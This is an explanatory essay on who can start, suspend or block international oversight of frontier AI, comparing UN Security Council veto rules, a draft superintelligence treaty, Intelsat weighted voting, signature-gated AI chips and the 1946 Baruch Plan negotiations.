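# Who can start or block international oversight of frontier AI: referral, deferral and veto powers

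## How international oversight is started, suspended and blocked

International oversight means that several states set up a common body, let it check what governments or companies do on their territory, and give it some way to respond to a breach. Such bodies exist for nuclear energy, chemical weapons and war crimes. None exists for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), though researchers and governments have proposed several.

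An international oversight body needs a trigger, which is the formal act or event that starts its oversight, inspection or enforcement in a particular case. A treaty can describe inspections in great detail and still produce none if those entitled to start one never do, or if one member can always stop them. The treaty's practical effect therefore depends heavily on its rules about who may start, suspend or block a case.

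### The stages of a case

Suppose a group of states has agreed to limit how large a training run a company may carry out without outside checks, and a company in one of those states secretly goes over the limit.

Before international oversight can start, someone has to detect the AI development that calls for it. An employee may disclose it, or a foreign government may notice how much power a data centre draws. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is at the frontier, and that training computation serves as a stand-in because it is measurable. The paper also found that safety expertise and computing resources were concentrated in a few companies, mostly in the United States. Detection may therefore depend on the company under suspicion, or on its home government.

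Someone then has to report the suspicion in a form that the body must deal with. Some treaties give that right to any member state, others to the body's own staff. A board of member states or a single official, such as a prosecutor, may decide whether to open a case, or a rule may require the body to open one. An inspection follows, and no treaty fully removes the host state's power to obstruct it, because the state's police control access to the site. The inspectors record what they saw, and either they or the member states, by vote, may decide whether it amounts to a breach (the finding). The last stage is the consequence, such as sanctions or an order to stop, and a different organisation often decides on it.

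In nuclear oversight, different bodies handle inspection, referral and sanctions. Under the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report a breach to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 states. The board decides whether to report the breach to the United Nations Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A state can therefore avoid these sanctions by stopping the case at any one stage.

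### Referral, deferral, veto and consensus

A referral sends a case to a body that can investigate or act on it. The International Criminal Court, for example, tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In March 2005 the Security Council referred the situation in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the court, although Sudan had not joined it.

A deferral suspends a case that is already open, usually for a fixed time. Article 16 of the International Criminal Court's statute lets the UN Security Council halt an investigation or prosecution for twelve months and renew the halt.

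A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that otherwise has enough votes. In August 1972, China used it to keep Bangladesh out of the United Nations. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, includes this case among many.

Under consensus, a body adopts a decision only if no member objects, so any member can block it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works this way, and Pakistan has for years used the rule to block the start of negotiations on a treaty about bomb-making material. The Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required unanimity, which also let any member block action. Security Council Report attributes the League's gridlock to this requirement.

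### The default outcome

The default outcome is what happens if the members cannot agree. Changing it can reverse the effect of a veto, even if the voting rule stays the same.

The Security Council votes in the same way on referrals to the International Criminal Court and on deferrals of the court's investigations. A permanent member that wants to protect a suspect can block a referral by voting no. But an investigation continues unless the Council agrees to defer it, so a veto doesn't help the member stop one. It has to find eight other votes in favour of a deferral and persuade the other four permanent members not to vote against it.

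Under a reverse decision rule, a measure goes ahead unless a set number of members vote to stop it. Vetoes in two treaties can therefore help opposite sides, depending on whether measures go ahead or fail by default. A proposal for an AI body that includes a veto is incomplete unless it also specifies the default outcome.

Hausenloy and Dennis observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely accessible. If that pace holds, a twelve-month deferral copied from the International Criminal Court's rules into an AI treaty could outlast the reason for the inspection, which would make it close to a permanent block.

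### Article 27 of the UN Charter

When people argue about vetoes, most have the UN Security Council's voting rule in mind. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others, which the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, elects for two-year terms. The permanent members' veto goes back to a deal that the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States struck at Yalta in February 1945.

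Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each member of the Security Council one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

Read literally, that phrase would let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining. According to *Squaring the Circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011), delegates at the San Francisco conference, which wrote the Charter, understood it in roughly that way. The Soviet Union then set a precedent for a looser reading, and the Council now requires only that no permanent member vote against. In 2020, resolution 2504 passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, for the first time since 1973, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website that updates a standard handbook on the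 Council.

The Security Council veto does not apply to procedural questions, including whether the Council takes up a subject. Members must vote to adopt an agenda before a formal meeting can proceed. The website The Procedure of the UN Security Council calls this vote the "chokepoint" for anyone who wants to prevent the meeting, and counts nineteen such votes since 2000, sixteen of them over objections to the subject itself. No permanent member can win one of these votes alone. But the permanent members claimed at San Francisco that deciding whether a question is procedural is itself subject to veto. A permanent member could then veto first the claim that the matter is procedural and then the proposal, which diplomats call the double veto.

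Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on it. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), this duty applies only if the decision is substantive, there is a dispute, the member is a party to it, and the decision falls under the Charter's provisions on peaceful settlement (Chapter VI, or Article 52(3) on regional arrangements). It does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force.

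Sources disagree on whether the duty to abstain has ever worked. Hosli and colleagues write that obligatory abstention has never occurred, because a state can always argue that the matter is a "situation" and not a "dispute". Security Council Report lists six members that abstained on this ground, explicitly or implicitly, between 1946 and 1960: Argentina, Egypt, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. That list is the better evidence because it cites the meeting records for each case, but its last entry is from 23 June 1960.

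The Council did not apply the abstention rule in March 2014, when Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have denied any validity to the referendum in Crimea. The draft called for a peaceful settlement through dialogue, which placed it within Chapter VI, yet Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, found that no Council member at the meeting said Russia had to abstain. Two years later, Ukraine's representative complained that members were blatantly ignoring the provision. For AI, the rule's narrow scope is probably a bigger problem than its disuse. Even if members revived the rule, a permanent member could still veto sanctions over a breach by one of its own companies, because sanctions fall under Chapter VII, which the rule does not cover.

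Changing any of this requires a Charter amendment, which needs two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones, so any permanent member can block a change to the veto. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments up to the end of 2025: 155 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 21 by China and 18 by France. The total also includes two vetoes cast in private meetings, which are not in the country figures. The number of blocked proposals had reached 265 by 7 April 2026, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026).

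### Counting the votes

A blocking coalition is the smallest group that can stop a decision. On a substantive question in the Security Council, one permanent member can block alone, but it takes seven elected members to do so. A proposal needs nine votes, so if all five permanent members are in favour, it passes with the support of four of the ten elected members and fails with three. An elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote. On a procedural question, any seven of the fifteen members can block, whether permanent or elected.

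| Type of decision | Votes needed | Smallest group that can block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive | Nine, with no permanent member against | One permanent member, or seven elected members |
| Procedural | Any nine | Any seven members |

Comparing one against seven understates the gap because it leaves out how often a member's vote decides the outcome. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of this in 1954. In their model, the fifteen members join in support of a proposal one at a time, in random order, until one member's support is enough to make it pass. The standard name for that member is the pivotal voter (Brooks, Šarčević and Volić, 2022, *Weighted Simple Games and the Topology of Simplicial Complexes*). A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, and all members' shares add up to 1.

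For the Council the calculation is short, if we require a yes from all five permanent members. An elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth, with the five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members ahead of it. There are 84 ways to pick those three, 8! ways to order the eight members in front and 6! ways to order the six behind, out of 15! orders in total:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019

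So each elected member has an index of about 0.002. Together the ten hold less than 2 percent of the voting power. The five permanent members share the rest, with about 0.196 each, roughly 100 times as much as an elected member.

That ratio depends on the index used. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, notes that it falls to about 10 to 1 under the Banzhaf index and about 2.5 to 1 under the Deegan-Packel index, and that critics of a voting rule have a reason to quote the large figure and supporters the small one. The Banzhaf index ignores the order in which members join and counts the winning groups that would fail if a given member left, which is 848 for a permanent member and 84 for an elected one. The Deegan-Packel index considers only winning groups in which every member is needed, which here means the five permanent members plus exactly four elected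 ones. A permanent member is in all of those groups and an elected member is in 40% of them, which gives the ratio of 2.5 to 1.

All three figures treat a permanent member's abstention as a block, though in practice it isn't one. They also reflect the voting rule more than how members behave. Hosli and colleagues point out that members rarely vote against a draft in the Council, largely because they trade votes and apply pressure beforehand, and that a draft likely to fail usually never reaches a vote. The count of 265 blocked proposals therefore excludes any that were dropped earlier under threat of a veto.

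A single index is also a poor guide to who can trigger action, because it combines the power to start something with the power to stop it. Any of the Council's five permanent members can block a proposal alone, but no member has much power to get one passed. Even a permanent member needs eight other votes and no objection from the other four permanent members. Under the same simplified rule, if all fifteen members chose yes or no by tossing a coin, only 848 of the 32,768 possible results would pass a proposal, about 2.6 percent.

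### Frontier AI today

No international body has a general power to open a case against a frontier AI developer. In 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions that international institutions could perform, including setting safety standards, monitoring compliance through audits and licences, and controlling inputs such as chips. They named existing efforts to build consensus and write standards, but none to monitor compliance. The same year Hausenloy and Dennis advised the UN to build norms and leave technical regulation aside, because the UN had little capacity for technical oversight.

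New institutions have appeared since, but they have not filled the gap. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union. That market is large, but the Commission is still a regional regulator. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but this has not produced a general power to open cases. The Security Council could in principle declare an AI development a threat to peace and act on it, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.

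Four views compete over who should hold the missing power:

- The leading AI states must hold a veto, because they would otherwise stay outside and the body would oversee everyone except the developers that matter.
- No state should be able to block the trigger, because the states with the most advanced developers have the strongest reasons to block it.
- All states should decide together, because the risks reach people in countries that have no frontier developers and no permanent seat.
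- No international body should hold a trigger at all, and national governments should oversee their own developers and make agreements with one another where they see the need.

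## The view that the leading AI states must hold a veto

Supporters of a veto for the leading AI states argue that an agreement without the United States and China would control nothing that matters, because most frontier development happens in those two countries. They also argue that neither government will let other states decide what its own security requires. If both claims are true, an oversight body will never have both countries as members unless each of them can block its decisions.

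*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns this view into a complete draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and published it in November 2025. The treaty would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the total number of calculations used in training) and put runs above 10^22 FLOP under supervision.

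Scher and colleagues support the first claim by estimating how quickly others would catch up. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. So both countries have to take part and bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow, because members would get security and access to AI chips, and the two countries could impose sanctions on states that refuse.

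Only the second claim supports a veto. The first shows that the two countries must be members, but a state can be a member of a body that it cannot block. Whether great powers accept such terms depends on bargaining, and the record of earlier treaties is mixed. Scher and colleagues write that powerful states will join only if it suits their national security and economic interests. That is true of almost any treaty, and it doesn't show that a veto is necessary, since a narrow mandate or a right to withdraw might also suit those interests.

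### Who can block what in the draft treaty

The draft sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit more. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body, and approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of a site at short notice because another state suspects a breach. The technical body employs the specialists who track chips, review planned training runs and define which research the treaty restricts.

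The council needs consensus to make any "proactive" decision. The technical body's decisions follow a reverse decision rule, so they stand unless at least one council member vetoes them.

| Decision | Who must agree | If one council member objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change to a technical definition or method | The technical body | The change fails |
| Emergency change to a limit | The Director-General, then both members after thirty days | The change lapses after thirty days at the latest |
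| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
| Challenge inspection | Both members | No inspection takes place |
| Amendment to the treaty | Both members | The text stays as it is |
| Protective action, such as sabotage of a data centre | The acting state | The action can still go ahead |

Keeping the council small makes agreement easier. If every member had to agree and each voted by coin toss, a council of two would pass a quarter of its proposals and a council of seven would pass one in 128. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that an agreement can respond faster when fewer parties must approve a change. Even in a council of two, however, either member could paralyse the system without vetoing any case, by refusing to adopt a budget.

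Scher and colleagues also present the consensus rule as a safeguard against governments that want to relax the limits under short-term pressure. But the rule also makes the limits hard to tighten, and a fixed limit allows more capable AI as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after three years what takes 27 times as much computation today. The treaty's ban on research into better training methods should slow this trend, but a member that wanted more capable AI would still gain from deadlock.

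The Director-General's emergency power only partly offsets the veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size at which states must declare a chip cluster, or the boundary of restricted research. After thirty days the change needs the council's approval, so one member can end it by withholding approval. A member might be able to end it sooner, because each has a general veto over the technical body's decisions and the draft makes no clear exception for emergencies.

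A lapse matters less for a training limit than for a research ban. Suppose the Director-General lowers the threshold above which training is banned from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and the change lapses. Runs between those figures become legal again, but they still need approval from both countries' inspectors, so the member that wanted the lower limit can refuse them one by one. Research has no second check, so if a new research ban lapses, laboratories can return to whatever the old rules allowed.

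### A training run in a third state

Suppose Brazil has joined the treaty, and a group of its universities plans a training run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100 Nvidia H100 chips would finish it in about six days. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly eighty times as much computation.

Brazil reports the plan to the technical body and gives its staff supervised access to all the training code and data. The technical body can refuse the training run if that access is inadequate. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the data centre to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either side may refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no grounds for refusal, no deadline and no appeal.

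Brazil has few remedies if the American inspectors say no. It can raise a dispute, and the United States then has five days to explain itself. After that, Brazil can ask the council to help settle it, but the council decides by consensus and the United States sits on it. Brazil can recommend an amendment, which the council can ignore. It can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it must hand over its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. If Brazil goes ahead with the run anyway, Article II presumes that it is trying to build superintelligence. That exposes it to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military action.

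The rule also binds the United States and China, since a run of this size in either country needs the other's approval. But either can retaliate against a refusal by blocking the other's runs, which Brazil can't do. The technical body also passes information about declared runs to both governments, so Brazilian developers would reveal their plans to the home governments of their strongest competitors. Nothing in the procedure would stop an inspector from rejecting a run for commercial reasons and calling it a safety decision.

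If the aim is to prevent dangerous training, a veto at this stage at least errs on the safe side, because no training happens when states disagree. When they disagree about an inspection, the inspection is blocked and training can continue without it.

### When a council member is the suspect

Suppose Japan obtains evidence of an undeclared data centre in one of the two council states. Under Article X, Japan can request a challenge inspection, and the technical body's analysts can also bring evidence to the council. The council may then ask for more information, propose an inspection or do nothing. It can call for an inspection only by consensus. If it does, the host must grant access within 24 hours to a team that both Japan and the host have approved.

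The articles on the council, inspections, disputes and protective actions don't take away a member's vote in its own case, so the draft as written lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. Even Article 27 of the UN Charter, despite its gaps, requires a party to some disputes to abstain. Scher and colleagues modelled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and they don't explain why they reversed the default. In their commentary on Article X, they call challenge inspections a critical function and warn that, without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals will cheat, a concern that fits badly with a consensus rule.

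The same vote would protect the suspect at later stages. Under Article XI, the council determines whether a party has broken the treaty, and it can then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If the council admits more members, an ally could block the case, so a suspect may not need its own vote.

The member's protection is limited because, under Article VII, inspectors and monitoring equipment check declared data centres continuously, in council states as elsewhere, without a council vote each time. The technical body may allow foreign inspectors less access to sites that are sensitive for national security, but undeclared sites are the larger gap, because a government would put a forbidden project there.

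Article XII also lets a state act without the Executive Council's permission. If the state has credible evidence that another state is trying to develop superintelligence, it may take "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the state must first try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but if its usual consensus rule applies, a member that took the action could block a finding against itself.

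A council member can thus block an inspection, but its veto cannot stop another state from attacking it. If the United States suspected China of hiding a project and China vetoed the inspection, the United States would be left with sanctions, sabotage and force against a country with nuclear weapons. Inspections are meant to settle such suspicions before states consider those measures.

The obvious fix is to exclude a suspected member from the vote. In a council of two, each rival could then order inspections of the other without its consent. The draft already limits abuse of this power by capping challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country and letting the inspected state approve the inspectors. The fix is also compatible with the argument for a veto, because a government that refuses to let others rewrite its obligations may still accept inspections under obligations it has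 already agreed to.

### Would the two states judge themselves?

The main objection to the draft is that the two states most in need of oversight would judge themselves. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that each would watch the other. Under Article X, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, built on their intelligence services. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. No party may interfere with another's satellites and other remote sensing or deliberately hide activities from them. Parties must also offer asylum to whistleblowers, so an engineer on a secret project in one country could report it and find protection in the other.

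This follows the practice of American and Soviet arms control, in which each side was responsible for checking the other. It works best for large sites. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips hard to hide, and they think intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet a cluster of 1,000 would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days.

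For clusters of that size, they rate satellites only somewhat useful for international verification, and physical inspections very useful. They also rate supply-chain records and whistleblowers very useful, but these mostly help investigators work out where to look. Inspectors still have to enter the building, and the suspected member can prevent that.

National verification also does not settle what happens after a state detects a breach. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. Withdrawal is a poor remedy under a treaty meant to stop a race, because it restarts the race.

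The reply is less reassuring for the other parties. They have no right to receive all the information, and the rivalry between the two members protects them only while it lasts. If the United States and China agreed to exempt their own projects, the other parties could not stop them, because the council can amend the treaty on its own.

### Weighted votes on the Intelsat model

Weighting votes by each state's stake is another way to give a leading state control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, examines this approach for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at practically all economically valuable mental work. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite communications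 system.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 percent at the start. New members could together hold at most 17 percent, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined. Forethought says this left the United States with at least 50.5 percent, but 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9. A starting share of about 61 percent would fit the 50.5 percent figure.

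The United States held more than half the votes, so it could block anything and pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5 points between them, and the European members held the rest. A united Europe could hold up a budget for sixty days, after which the United States could pass it with the other three. Europe could permanently block the important decisions that the sixty-day rule did not cover. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, so the voting weights probably mattered mainly as a background to bargaining.

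American control was also temporary. In return for a quick agreement on favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new agreements capped its votes at 40 percent. Those who accept a veto reluctantly might want a similar time limit, since neither the UN Charter nor the draft by Scher and colleagues sets an end date for the privileged members' powers. But the deal depended on a shared expectation that the American lead in satellites would shrink. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a deal if it expects its dominance in AI to grow.

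In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) bases a proposal on this history, which he describes as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. A small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the members would ban frontier training outside it. In the full text, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the gains come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. An American majority would do little to restrain an American government, so guarding against dictatorship would depend on other safeguards, such as spreading control over the chips and finished models among the members.

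China's exclusion is the larger gap by the standard of the veto's own supporters. The United States kept the original Intelsat talks to a small group, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay negotiations at the UN, and the Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971. That system stayed small and did little harm, but a rival AGI project might do a great deal of harm. Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but considers a small group of allies much more feasible.

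Weighted voting could in principle work with two leading states. Suppose the United States and China each held 40 percent of the votes and all other states together held 20 percent. If a decision needed more than 60 percent, either of the two could block it, as in the draft treaty. If it needed more than 80 percent, the two would also need votes from at least some of the other states. The higher threshold would give smaller states some of the protection that America's allies had in Intelsat and that states outside the draft treaty's council lack.

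An Intelsat for AI would still mainly develop AI. Its members could vote to pause their own project, but they would need a separate way to start oversight of a secret project in a country that had not joined.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would instead leave development to companies with shareholders from many countries, under a framework set by government. He argues that this is more practical than a new Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. But owning shares alone would not entitle foreign investors' governments to start or stop an inspection.

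### Chips that need several states' signatures

Voting rules work only if governments respect the result. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how states could build a veto into AI chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and control what the chip may compute. It could, for instance, block the training of a model above a compute threshold unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

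The processor would accept new rules only with the right cryptographic signatures. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would each hold a secret digital key, and the manufacturer would load the matching public keys into every processor. In the basic version, all approvers must sign, so each can veto new rules. No state could abandon the agreement overnight, because it could not rewrite the rules on its own chips. A state with a chip industry could still leave gradually by making chips without the processor.

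An approver could keep outdated rules in force by refusing to sign new ones. Aarne and Petrie therefore have each set of rules expire after a set period, for example three months. If the chips shut down at that point, any approver can threaten to disable everyone's chips unless it gets what it wants. If a single signature can extend the old rules, a state can publicly sign a new restriction and secretly extend the old rules on some of its own chips. Their basic version requires a majority to extend the rules, but with only three approvers, two could refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

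They also consider deliberately keeping the shutdown, at least for chips used in AI research and development. Development would then continue only while every major approver agreed to it, so a veto would stop the technology. Under the draft treaty's inspection rule, a veto stops the oversight instead.

Another version would require k out of n votes for new rules. A state could then block a rule alone if it held at least n − k + 1 votes (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few). With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state would need four votes to block, because if it held only three, the other seven would be enough to pass the rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, because the others could otherwise pass rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country. This is a better argument for a veto than a general appeal to sovereignty,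 because it identifies a specific abuse that the veto would prevent. But the approver least worried about AI would then set the level of caution for everyone, since no new restriction could pass without its approval.

The veto becomes more dangerous if one approver has secretly found a way to break the protection on its own chips. It could then run whatever it liked and refuse to sign any change to the rules that still bound everyone else. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. They conclude that an agreement in which states only verify one another's compliance would probably be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could respond at once, without first having to remove a lock on its own chips.

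## The view that no state should be able to block the trigger

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could vote down an inspection of its own data centres. Critics of any such veto argue that it leaves both countries without oversight. A state that can block an inspection of itself will be least willing to accept one when it has something to hide. Other governments can't infer much from a refusal, because an innocent state may also refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets.

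Critics also argue that weak states will stop consenting to a rule that binds only them. An AI agreement would need their consent because it would depend on customs records and data-centre inspections in many countries, and on suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government that must open its own sites while the United States and China can close theirs has a reason to cooperate slowly or leave the agreement.

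Weak states sometimes accept unequal terms. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and nearly every other state has joined it. But the other states received promises in return, including help with peaceful nuclear technology, and an unequal AI treaty would probably have to offer something similar.

In 1946 the United States proposed oversight without a veto for atomic energy, at a time when it alone had the bomb.

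### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to study how to control atomic energy. The State Department prepared the American position with the help of a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading expert. The two groups' report appeared in March 1946.

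The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could keep states from making bombs, because a peaceful nuclear industry goes through most of the steps needed to make one. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. States would keep only activities the consultants considered safe, such as running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which they wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed.

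This design made a violation easy to recognise. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such national plant was a breach, whatever its government said it was for. A state could seize one of the Authority's plants, but it would have to throw out the international staff. According to Wu's study for the US Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the board estimated that the state would then need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a significant threat. Other states could use that year to respond, and the board expected the response to be war. The board did not say in its report who would decide whether to go to war, because it considered that a political question outside its task.

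There would probably be less warning with AI, because a government that seized a data centre could use the chips, and any finished models stored there, almost at once.

### Baruch's additions

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American plan. Baruch thought the report offered little security beyond a warning of three months to a year, which he expected technical progress to shorten. On 14 June 1946, at the commission's opening session, he proposed punishing violators and barring permanent members from vetoing the punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said. He argued that a long debate would use up the time for preventive action.

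A later American memorandum named five violations on which the Security Council would act without a veto:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

The Authority would take administrative decisions itself. The Council could enforce decisions on less serious breaches as procedural matters, again without a veto. The UN commission later recommended that no government have a veto over the control agency's own work, so a suspected state could not have vetoed an inspection.

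Baruch had little expert support for sanctions. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed them, apparently because they thought sanctions were unworkable in the political conditions of the time. Of the military leaders Baruch consulted, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz had doubts and Carl Spaatz was in favour. Truman approved the proposal anyway.

It reversed American policy. A year earlier the United States had insisted on a veto in the UN Charter because it would not let the Security Council send American forces to war without American consent. Wu attributes the change to the bomb's destructive power and to growing distrust of the Soviet Union, which American officials expected to break the agreement and then veto the punishment.

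The proposal formally treated all permanent members alike, but they had very different prospects in a majority vote. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision, so without a veto it took five members to block one. The Soviet Union could count on two votes, its own and Poland's, while the United States could expect most of the other members to side with it. Abolishing a veto gives power to whoever can assemble a majority, and the Soviet government could see that this was the United States.

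### Soviet objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a counterproposal on 19 June. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, a system of control would follow, and the permanent members would keep their veto. Gromyko considered their unanimity the basis of the Council's work, and in July he said that abandoning it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal". Columbia Journalism School's *1946* includes a speech containing a further objection, that sanctions without a veto would contradict the UN Charter.

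The United States replied that states would enter the arrangement freely and that the exception covered only atomic energy. Both sides were partly right. A separate treaty cannot rewrite the Council's voting rule, but the permanent members could promise in a treaty not to use their vetoes in certain cases. If one of them broke the promise, its vote would probably still block the decision.

According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July 1946 that the Soviet plan presupposed Security Council action, with sanctions if necessary. But if the veto stayed, the Council could not punish the Soviet Union without Soviet consent. Gromyko also said that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

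The Soviet government had a better argument about the order of the steps. The American plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a late stage. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan without losing much. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

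If an agreement is carried out in stages, a state can block it by holding up one stage, even if the voting rule gives that state no veto. An AI treaty would have this flaw if every country had to declare its data centres before the leading country paused any training.

### The vote of December 1946

In December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Wu places it in the Atomic Energy Commission, which fits the count of twelve because the commission had twelve members and the Council eleven. The distinction matters because the commission could only make recommendations. It sent its report to the Council on 31 December, but the Council could not agree and sent the matter back in March 1947.

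The two sides may have been closer on the trigger itself than their quarrel over sanctions suggests. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency carry out inspections under its own rules and take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu uses, thought the Americans should have explored what that phrase covered, though it may have covered very little. Wu blames Baruch's refusal to compromise for the missed chance, but by her own account he had resigned after the December vote, so his successors share the responsibility.

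The commission did not accept the Soviet amendments. In the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's reports, and with it a plan to limit the veto.

### How much the veto clause was to blame

Bechhoefer concluded that the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason", because it turned a discussion of technical control into a dispute about relations between the great powers. Wu, writing in 1972, also saw the clause as a major obstacle but thought relations between those powers were the main source of the difficulty. She acknowledged that the reasoning behind Soviet policy was still uncertain.

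Later research gives the clause less weight. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. From August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the army had shrunk since the war, and they expected the American monopoly to last for years. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to attack, a conflict that better diplomacy could hardly have removed.

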